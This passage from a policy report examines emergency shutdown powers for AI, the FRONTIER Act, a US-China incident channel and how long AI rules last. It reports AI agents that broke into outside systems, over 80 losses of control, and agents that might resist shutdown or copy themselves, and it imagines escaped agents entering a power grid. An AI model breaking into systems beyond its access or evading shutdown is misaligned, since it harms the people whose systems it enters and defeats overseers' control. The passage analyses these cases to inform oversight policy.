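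Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom expects the new administration to finish the work, but five or six months later.

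The legal delay could be longer than that. Under California's constitution, an ordinary law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, so a law from a session that ended on December 23, 2026, would start on March 24, 2027. An ordinary bill passed in mid-2027 would start on January 1, 2028. The chance that danger arrives between the two start dates is 28% if the average wait for it, counted from legislators' return on December 7, is two years, and 7% if it is ten. If legislators passed the bill as an urgency measure in either session, the gap would shrink to roughly the five or six months Newsom mentioned.

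A special session would give legislators only a few weeks to define an emergency and write an appeal process for a power that could cut off products used by millions of people. They could reduce the risk of drafting mistakes by passing the reporting and shutdown rules first and leaving the testing standards for the regular session.

### Three proposed shutdown powers

Congress is also considering emergency powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had probably drafted it before they knew about OpenAI's role. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier developer's model. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the secretary of homeland security a shutdown power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects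 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills.

| | California's proposal | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security |
| Evidence | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The system has caused one of certain catastrophic incidents |
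| Speed | The order takes effect immediately | A provisional order can follow a preliminary determination | After the incident |
| Appeal | The developer can ask a court to suspend the order | Normally, review in federal court | Normally, review in federal court |

The Kill Switch Act has the weakest trigger because its shutdown power applies only after harm has happened. That would be too late to prevent a first catastrophe, though it could still stop a second attack. The Act would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down.

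Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows earlier action, defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match SB 53's, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill's written finding would improve on the June export-control letter to Anthropic, which came without an explanation. But a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so the commerce secretary could sometimes act on incomplete evidence. This is sensible if the danger is growing by the hour, as long as the order expires soon or a court reviews it promptly.

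California's trigger is broader because a serious risk of losing human control would be enough to justify intervention. The state could intervene only when the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the system. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. After each order, OES would investigate and update its guidance.

The three powers probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. While it was happening, officials didn't know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. By July 21 the attack was over and OpenAI had begun to contain its agents, so it would have been hard to meet California's condition that the company couldn't or wouldn't act. The two federal triggers would have been even harder to meet, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Shutdown powers are most useful when a company learns of a danger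 and keeps going, perhaps because it fears falling behind a competitor.

In a letter dated October 15, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model's release, internal use or further development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that OpenAI supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block models. A judge would be a better check on an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons. But judges would have to understand unfamiliar technical evidence quickly, because even a few hours could matter if agents were spreading. California's proposal avoids this delay by letting the order take effect before the court reviews it.

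Anthropic also warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred more limited measures, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer. Such measures suit its commercial interests, but they are also good emergency practice. The June shutdown of Fable 5 cut off security workers along with everyone else. Officials will be more willing to act early if they don't have to cut off every hospital and business that depends on a model.

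The federal bills have less chance of taking effect soon. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It has 11 cosponsors from both parties, but unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but the president would still have to sign the bill or both chambers override his veto. The act would also replace some state rules with a national standard, which could slow negotiations with states that already have stronger rules.

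The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules may be as valuable as its emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and one of them is any loss of control of a model. That would fill the main gap in SB 53. However, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the office that receives these reports would also have to license auditors, write detailed rules and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders. With that many duties and few staff, it could miss an important report.

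### Stopping copied and open models

A shutdown order works best when the developer keeps the only copies of a model's weights on computers it controls. Engineers can then stop training, cut off users and disable every agent that relies on the model. Somebody still has to test the procedure, because an agent might interfere with it or start copies elsewhere. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, California's report recommends regular independent tests for this and containment plans that include cloud companies.

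If someone steals the weights, an order to the developer has no effect on the stolen copy. Officials have to find the computers running it and persuade or compel their owners to turn them off. A cloud company could turn them off within minutes if it knew which customer was using them. If the computers belonged to a criminal group or a hostile government, the United States might have no legal way to shut them down.

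Openly released models are even harder to control, since thousands of people may have downloaded the weights. A government can order a website to remove the weights and large cloud companies to stop running the model, which makes it less convenient to use but doesn't delete private copies. The California report says that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

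For these models, officials have to act before release or prepare to limit the damage afterward. Preparing means patching software, protecting hospitals and power companies, and giving defenders early access to models that can find the same flaws an attacker would.

### Preparations that need no new law

Governments and developers can begin much of this work now. The quickest improvement is a list of contacts at the main AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. It should include foreign governments, as the Medicare case shows. A small team could probably assemble the list in two to four weeks and test it with calls at night and on weekends. Developers could also agree to search their records within 24 hours of a victim or agency asking for help identifying an attack.

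A tabletop exercise, in which officials and companies talk through an imaginary emergency, would take perhaps two or three months to prepare. CISA held its first on AI security incidents in June 2024 and published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. A new exercise could start with an attack from an unknown source and require participants to identify the developer, contact a foreign victim and shut down one agent. Within weeks, companies can run technical drills on their own systems to test whether their shutdown procedures work.

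Technical staff take longer to find. Britain had testers working on unreleased models 95 days after its 2023 summit, but it had strong support from the prime minister. Agencies with ordinary hiring procedures will probably need six months to a year. In the meantime, they could borrow specialists from national laboratories or hire outside evaluators, if they arrange security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules beforehand. Without such people, an official who receives a report within 48 hours may need weeks to understand it.

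Agencies and companies can also agree on thresholds without a statute. For example, a company could agree to call an agency within an hour if any agent reaches an outside system without permission, and to pause the relevant training run if a second agent does so. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in 60 days, so it is realistic to expect a similar agreement on emergencies in two or three months. Companies couldn't be fined for ignoring the agreement, but publishing the thresholds would make it harder for them to claim afterward that they hadn't known when to call.

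## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Australia is an American ally, yet its government took 84 days to learn that an AI agent had got into its Medicare portal. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese government system, Beijing might take them for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has opened.

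### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had already discussed the risks of AI at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай: Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. No second round of talks is known to have taken place before President Biden left office.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the subject again in trade talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national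 security. Trump and Xi then agreed on a channel during the visit, which ran from September 23 to 25.

The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's version is a list of eight outcomes, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Each government agreed "to establish" a communication channel but set no date for doing so.

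The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and claims that both leaders agreed on that term, while the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The difference probably doesn't matter yet, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to such systems would leave out the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

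On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported him as saying that the two countries were still establishing the channel.

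Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all.

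Officials had planned more detailed talks for later that month. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the talks were set for the 27th, and Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were leading the preparations through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

### Who would answer, and about what

Neither government has announced who will staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert must do, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November. Bessent and He, who run economic policy, can reach each other's presidents quickly, but they would need specialists to tell them what a rogue agent was doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing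 AI safety institutions. The American staff could work at CAISI, which already tests unreleased models.

Putting AI under the trade mechanism saved time because the two sides were already meeting, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the new American chip controls were causing friction at the Shenzhen summit.

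China has suspended or declined to use other channels when relations were bad. It suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The military talks have since resumed, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* describes two rounds in November 2026, one of them on crisis communication. Misunderstandings would be most dangerous during a confrontation, so technical staff should probably have their own line that keeps working when ministers stop talking.

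The governments also have to define what counts as an incident. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

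An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since no serious harm is known to have followed. Officials who send a message only after a hospital has shut down can explain what happened but can no longer prevent it. With a low threshold, however, officials might receive an alert about each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, and might stop reading the alerts carefully.

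Two levels of alert would help. Technical staff could exchange routine reports and pass anything involving a power grid or a hospital to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

### How a warning could prevent a catastrophe

Suppose an American company's agents escape a test one night and get into the control systems of a Chinese power company, during a tense week over Taiwan. A working channel could help in this order:

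1. The company traces the agents and tells the US government which model they run on and which internet addresses they are using.
2. An American duty officer sends this to a Chinese counterpart, with advice on blocking the agents.
3. Chinese engineers compare the message with their own records and isolate the affected systems before the power fails.
4. Chinese leaders learn that a failed test probably caused the intrusion, so they wait before retaliating.
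5. The company shuts the agents down, and the Chinese engineers see the activity stop.

Without the message, Chinese officials would see an American model attacking their power grid from American servers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't deliberate (cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

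A message alone might not convince Chinese officials that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could say the same thing. Records that Chinese engineers can check are better evidence, and so is a prompt shutdown. The United States would have to reveal technical details to provide that evidence, and the company might be reluctant to share them with a rival country. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

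The first and hardest step is identifying the developer responsible. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the US government could not have warned anyone that the company was responsible. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that an affected country could ask the other government to have its developers search their records.

Triolo says that before the two governments can answer such questions, both would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no enforceable federal requirement of this kind. California's SB 53 gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident to the state, which doesn't have to pass the report to Washington. Unless a company voluntarily tells federal officials, a warning could reach Beijing weeks after the attack.

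The channel's main use is to keep an accident from turning into a war, or to stop an intrusion while the victim still has time to act. Even a perfect channel would leave most of the danger in place. It wouldn't make a developer test a model, protect its weights or slow its research. It also can't deter a deliberate attack, and it does little about a system that has copied itself to servers nobody can find.

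### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

Bessent said in a television interview on November 20 that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. In Xinhua's account, Xi asked only that AI remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

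Such a rule could remove one route to catastrophe, in which a machine misreads a signal and starts a war before anyone can intervene. But its meaning depends on unpublished details. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, AI could still choose thousands of targets. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

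In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding covers far more but is less secure, because a later Chinese or American official could deny that it exists.

### What happened in 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis on October 28. Their governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link 235 days later and had it working 71 days after that. The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, so that each side could send exact text in its own language.

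American negotiators at disarmament talks had already proposed faster communications that April, so the crisis sped up an existing idea. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, developed in a similar way over a longer period.

| Agreement | Serious talks or proposal | Signed or announced | In operation or in force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
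| Moscow-Washington hotline | April 1962 | June 20, 1963 | August 30, 1963 | 16 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1955 | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | About 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 13, 1993 | April 29, 1997 | About 17 years |
| US-China AI channel | September 2026 | September 25, 2026 | Not known to be open | Unknown |

The final negotiations for the test ban took less than two weeks. Earlier talks had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The negotiators reached agreement by banning only the other kinds of tests, which each country could detect from a distance. Both countries continued testing underground for decades.

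The Chemical Weapons Convention needed inspections because a factory that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve gas. Diplomats had to agree on which chemicals to control, which plants inspectors could enter and how companies could protect their trade secrets. The treaty took effect more than four years after countries began signing it, and the US Senate approved it only five days before it took effect.

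If the AI channel took as long to go from agreement to operation as the hotline did, it would open on December 5, 2026. But the 1963 negotiators had settled more by the time they signed. Their agreement included an annex specifying the circuits and equipment, while the AI channel still lacks a definition of an incident.

The comparison with the 1963 hotline also makes the channel look more useful than it may be. Kennedy and Khrushchev each commanded his own country's missiles and knew whether he had ordered a launch. Private companies run today's AI agents, and a company and its government may both be unaware of what the agents have done. The hotline did help explain ambiguous military movements. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, and American aircraft headed for the scene. President Johnson knew who had sent the aircraft, so he could use the hotline to assure Moscow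 that they were only going to investigate.

### What the AI summits produced

The larger AI summits also moved quickly when they required little of participants. Britain announced the first one in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park less than five months later. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that recognized the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier models but did not require any of them to act on it.

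At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta and Amazon published their first ones around that deadline, so nine months was enough for large developers to produce new frameworks. California later made such frameworks compulsory. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's final declaration, which shows that later summits can build little on earlier ones if governments change their minds.

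Countries at the Seoul summit also agreed to link their AI testing institutes in a network. It first met six months later, in San Francisco, and presented a joint test of one of Meta's models. Shared methods can save smaller countries a lot of work. But China isn't a member, so the network couldn't be the channel the US and China need.

### Why limits on AI would take longer

A channel requires each side to share only the information it chooses to, whereas an agreement to limit training or deployment requires both sides to give something up, and each will want proof that the other has done so.

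Negotiators would first have to decide what to limit. American and EU laws already use different computation thresholds, and any fixed threshold goes out of date. If negotiators chose to limit deployment, they would have to decide whether a company's internal use counts. If internal use were exempt, a developer could obey the agreement and still use a dangerous model to build its successor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six ways for countries to check large-scale AI work without seeing each other's secrets, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programs. It concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on this work with confidence, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

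AI is in some ways easier to monitor than chemical weapons were, because frontier training uses huge data centers that satellites can see, and a handful of companies make the best chips. But an inspector outside a data center can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Model weights are also much easier to hide than a stockpile of nerve gas, because someone can copy them to a few disks.

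No one can predict with much confidence when a verification system will be working, because that depends on how urgently governments want it. If engineers need 18 months to build and test monitoring devices while diplomats negotiate, and approval and installation take another 18, the limits would start after three years. The chance that the danger will not have arrived by then is 22% if it takes two years to arrive on average, and 74% if it takes ten. On the forecasts cited in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a period of rapid capability growth could be over before the first device was installed. Inspections and staff interviews could start sooner, but each side would trust the results less.

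A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could drop it. The current administration seems unlikely to attempt either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, supports talks with other countries but warned that they must not "drift toward global governance," according to Stan. China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue an important pathway to global AI governance and wants the United Nations at the center of it.

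Competition makes agreement harder still. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. If so, China has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the US lead, and the United States has little reason to slow down. Chan told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

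Limits could still be worth pursuing because they could reduce risk much more than a channel would. Suppose a channel is certain to open in six months and removes 2% of catastrophic risk, while limits take three years and remove 30%. If the danger arrives in two years on average, pursuing limits has the higher expected value when their chance of adoption is above 23%. If it arrives in ten years on average, a 9% chance is enough. These figures ignore repeal and assume the danger arrives all at once, but they show why a short timeline favors the channel only if a treaty on limits is unlikely.

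Countries could also coordinate their laws without inspecting each other. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments required the same tests, each could enforce them at home. Neither could be sure the other was doing so, but many of the tests would be worth requiring anyway, because each government has its own reasons to keep domestic companies from losing control of a model. Bessent already expects the two sides to exchange testing methods, so this coordination could begin at an ordinary meeting of the dialogue.

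## Speed against durability

A measure that needs few people's consent is usually easy to start and to stop. For example, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel within a week of discussing one, and either could abandon it in a day. The table compares the seven cases on speed and durability as of early December 2026. Cases with several measures have more than one row.

| Measure | Lag | Time in force so far | Who can undo it | Known to have changed a developer's decision |
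|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order | 88 days from signature | 360 days; ended January 2025 | The president alone | No |
| State reporting laws (California's SB 53) | 359 days from introduction; 23 months from SB 1047 | 11 months | The legislature, the courts, or Congress through pre-emption | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 26 months from Parliament's draft; 38 months to enforcement | 16 months, 4 of them enforceable | The EU's full legislative procedure | No |
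| Chip controls on China | Interim rule, with no wait for comments | 50 months, with repeated changes | The Commerce Department or the president | Probably; Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | At most about five hours | 18 days; ended June 2026 | The commerce secretary | Yes; Anthropic switched off two models |
| Voluntary testing in Britain | 95 days from the Bletchley summit | 34 months | The government or any developer | Better safeguards, but no known change to a release |
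| White House accord | 93 days from signature to the auditor deadline | Two months, with the main deadlines still ahead | Any signatory | No |
| Company pauses after the break-ins | 5 to 29 days for OpenAI | Mostly a few weeks | The company | Yes, by the company's own choice |
| New emergency powers after the break-ins | Not adopted | None | Not applicable | No |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026; not known to be open | None known | Either government | No |

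Biden's order and the EU's model rules fit the expected pattern. Biden issued the order himself and the next president revoked it, while the EU took more than three years to make its rules enforceable and would need a long procedure to repeal them.

British testing is an exception to the pattern. It began almost as quickly as Biden's survey and has already lasted nearly three times as long, probably because it places little burden on developers. Anthropic's pledge to pause could have been far more burdensome, and the company dropped it after 29 months.

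The chip controls started quickly and have lasted more than four years, but officials have changed much of their content. When they approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, they kept the licensing system but gave up much of its purpose. Slow measures can be fragile too. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to begin.

Fast measures produced the clearest changes in developers' decisions, but this doesn't show that the slower laws have failed. In the case of the letter and the pauses, someone with the power to stop a model was responding to a particular danger, whereas SB 53 mostly collects information, much of it confidential. It is also still only a prediction that the newer laws will last.

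### Research on how long policies last

Sharece Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the survival of US executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. She found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when their views are further from those of the president who issued it. Many of these orders deal with routine administration, so a prominent order on AI is probably less secure than the average one.

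Her finding suggests that whether an order survives depends heavily on the next change of president. An order signed in early December 2026 would have about 25 months before the next inauguration. The chance that danger arrives in that time is about 65% if the average wait is two years, and 19% if it is ten. Biden signed his order with less than 15 months left in his term. An order is therefore worth more if it is signed early in a term, though the president who signed it can still revoke it.

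A statute's survival also depends on later elections. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected whether programs survived. A program is in more danger when a coalition very different from the one that passed it takes over.

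Government spending programs have recipients who would notice a cut and complain. A reporting duty on AI developers has few such defenders, because its benefits are spread across the public and its costs fall on a few rich companies. Unless both parties support them, AI rules may therefore be easier to remove than spending programs.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* (2023) gives the best evidence on whether winning a vote matters in the long run. He tracked more than 800 policies decided by close referendums in US states since 1900. Policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed should have been about equally popular, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the vote itself. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

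The result is a rough check on the repeal rate of 0.05 a year that the earlier coverage example assumed for a statute. Suppose the gap between passed and failed policies starts at 100 points and shrinks at a constant rate, as some winners are repealed and some losers pass later. If the gap is 40 points after 20 years, the rates of repeal and later passage add up to about 4.6% a year, so 0.05 is reasonable over that period. At the same rate, the gap would be only one point after a century. The actual gap is still large by then, which suggests that most reversals happen early, when a policy made for short timelines has to survive.

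Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to people losing interest after a vote, so that nobody reopens the question. The public is unlikely to lose interest in AI soon. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice in November 2026. AI laws may therefore be less stable than the average referendum result, in either direction.

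*Congress moves at tech pace* compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up in 2022 under an executive order. Its investigation of a Microsoft breach was well regarded, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was examining Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, created by statute, has lasted about sixty years. Two examples are weak evidence, and transport accidents have also kept the older board useful to both parties. Still, an AI incident board created by executive order could be dissolved during its first major investigation.

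### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State AI laws are also vulnerable because Congress can pre-empt, or override, all of them at once. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. By March 2026 supporters had twice failed to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills and were planning a third attempt, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports.

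President Trump tried a quicker route with Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws, and EPIC disputed the commission's authority too.

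An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but only a court or Congress can displace a state law. California passed SB 53 two months after the Senate vote, and no federal action is known to have displaced it.

Political pressure has achieved more. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

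A statute can be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act would have regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

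Federal pressure was only part of the reason. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original Colorado law, and it affected many ordinary businesses. SB 53 covers only a small number of developers, most of which already had safety frameworks, and it may have survived partly because it costs companies little. If so, a state law that adds audits and shutdown powers will probably face more opposition than SB 53 has.

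### The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause

The most serious threat to the state laws is now a bill that would also create federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan jointly released its first two versions, and Trahan alone released a summary of the third.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Effect on state law | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Blocks laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years |
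| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, introduced as H.R. 9925 | Blocks state duties on developers covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | None |
| November 19 | Trahan's summary of a revised bill | Lets stricter state laws stand and overrides weaker ones | Unknown, because the full text is unpublished |

The June draft limited pre-emption of state laws to three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The July bill dropped the time limit on pre-emption. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the clause has no end date, and the *Section-by-Section Summary*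 (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists none.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on December 1, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the FRONTIER Act, but he probably meant the June draft. Sources also disagree on when the bill was introduced. ARI gives a Tuesday, while LegiScan's record gives Thursday, July 23.

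Removing the time limit from a block on state AI laws matters less if danger is likely to arrive soon. If danger takes two years to arrive on average, there is a 78% chance that it arrives within three years, so a three-year block would do most of the harm of a permanent one. If the average is ten years, the chance is 26%, and the time limit would matter much more.

The start date may be the larger problem. ARI warns that pre-emption would begin immediately, while the federal system of outside verification would take years to build. The July text gives Commerce 180 days to issue the licensing rules. The largest developers could then have up to a year after the first license to hire a verifier, and the verifier's first report could take another six months. Even if Commerce met its deadline and issued a license the same day, these steps could take two years. The chance of danger arriving in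 those two years is 63% if the average wait is two years, and 18% if it is ten.

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill overall but asks that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. Companies would have to follow two sets of rules for a while, but the state rules on frontier models are already nearly identical to one another.

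*Congress moves at tech pace* points out another drafting risk in the July bill, which doesn't tie its pre-emption of state rules to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, pre-emption could remain, leaving developers bound by neither federal duties nor state rules. One sentence making pre-emption depend on the duties would prevent this.

Supporters of pre-emption want one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three similar laws for frontier developers.

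In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives a better argument for federal law. He thinks that serious AI risks will eventually need federal expertise, which takes years to build, and that Illinois cannot run a complex audit program as well as the Commerce Department could. But he judged the June draft harmful overall because it blocked too many state laws. He later called the narrower FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

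The November revision would address many of the objections by making the federal law a minimum that states could exceed. It would also make the system harder to dismantle. If a federal law and a state law each face a repeal rate of 0.05 a year, each has a 22% chance of being repealed within five years. The chance of losing both is about 5% if the repeals are independent, though one hostile Congress could remove both at once.

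Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. Either version would have to be reintroduced in January. At the December panel, Butler did not expect the president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one.

### Combining speed and durability

The simplest combination is an executive order followed by a statute. In the coverage example, the two together did much better on a two-year average than either alone, though the advantage shrank if the order delayed the statute. Work on the statute therefore has to start when the president signs the order, while the problem still has public attention. Splitting a large bill can also save time. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft would have gone to as many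 as eight House committees as a single bill. Its sponsors therefore divided it and introduced the safety provisions separately within seven weeks, but they left out some useful parts, including the draft's whistleblower protections.

A statute can also replace a flexible power with a narrower one. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get clearer rules than Anthropic had in June, but officials could no longer improvise if the new procedure failed.

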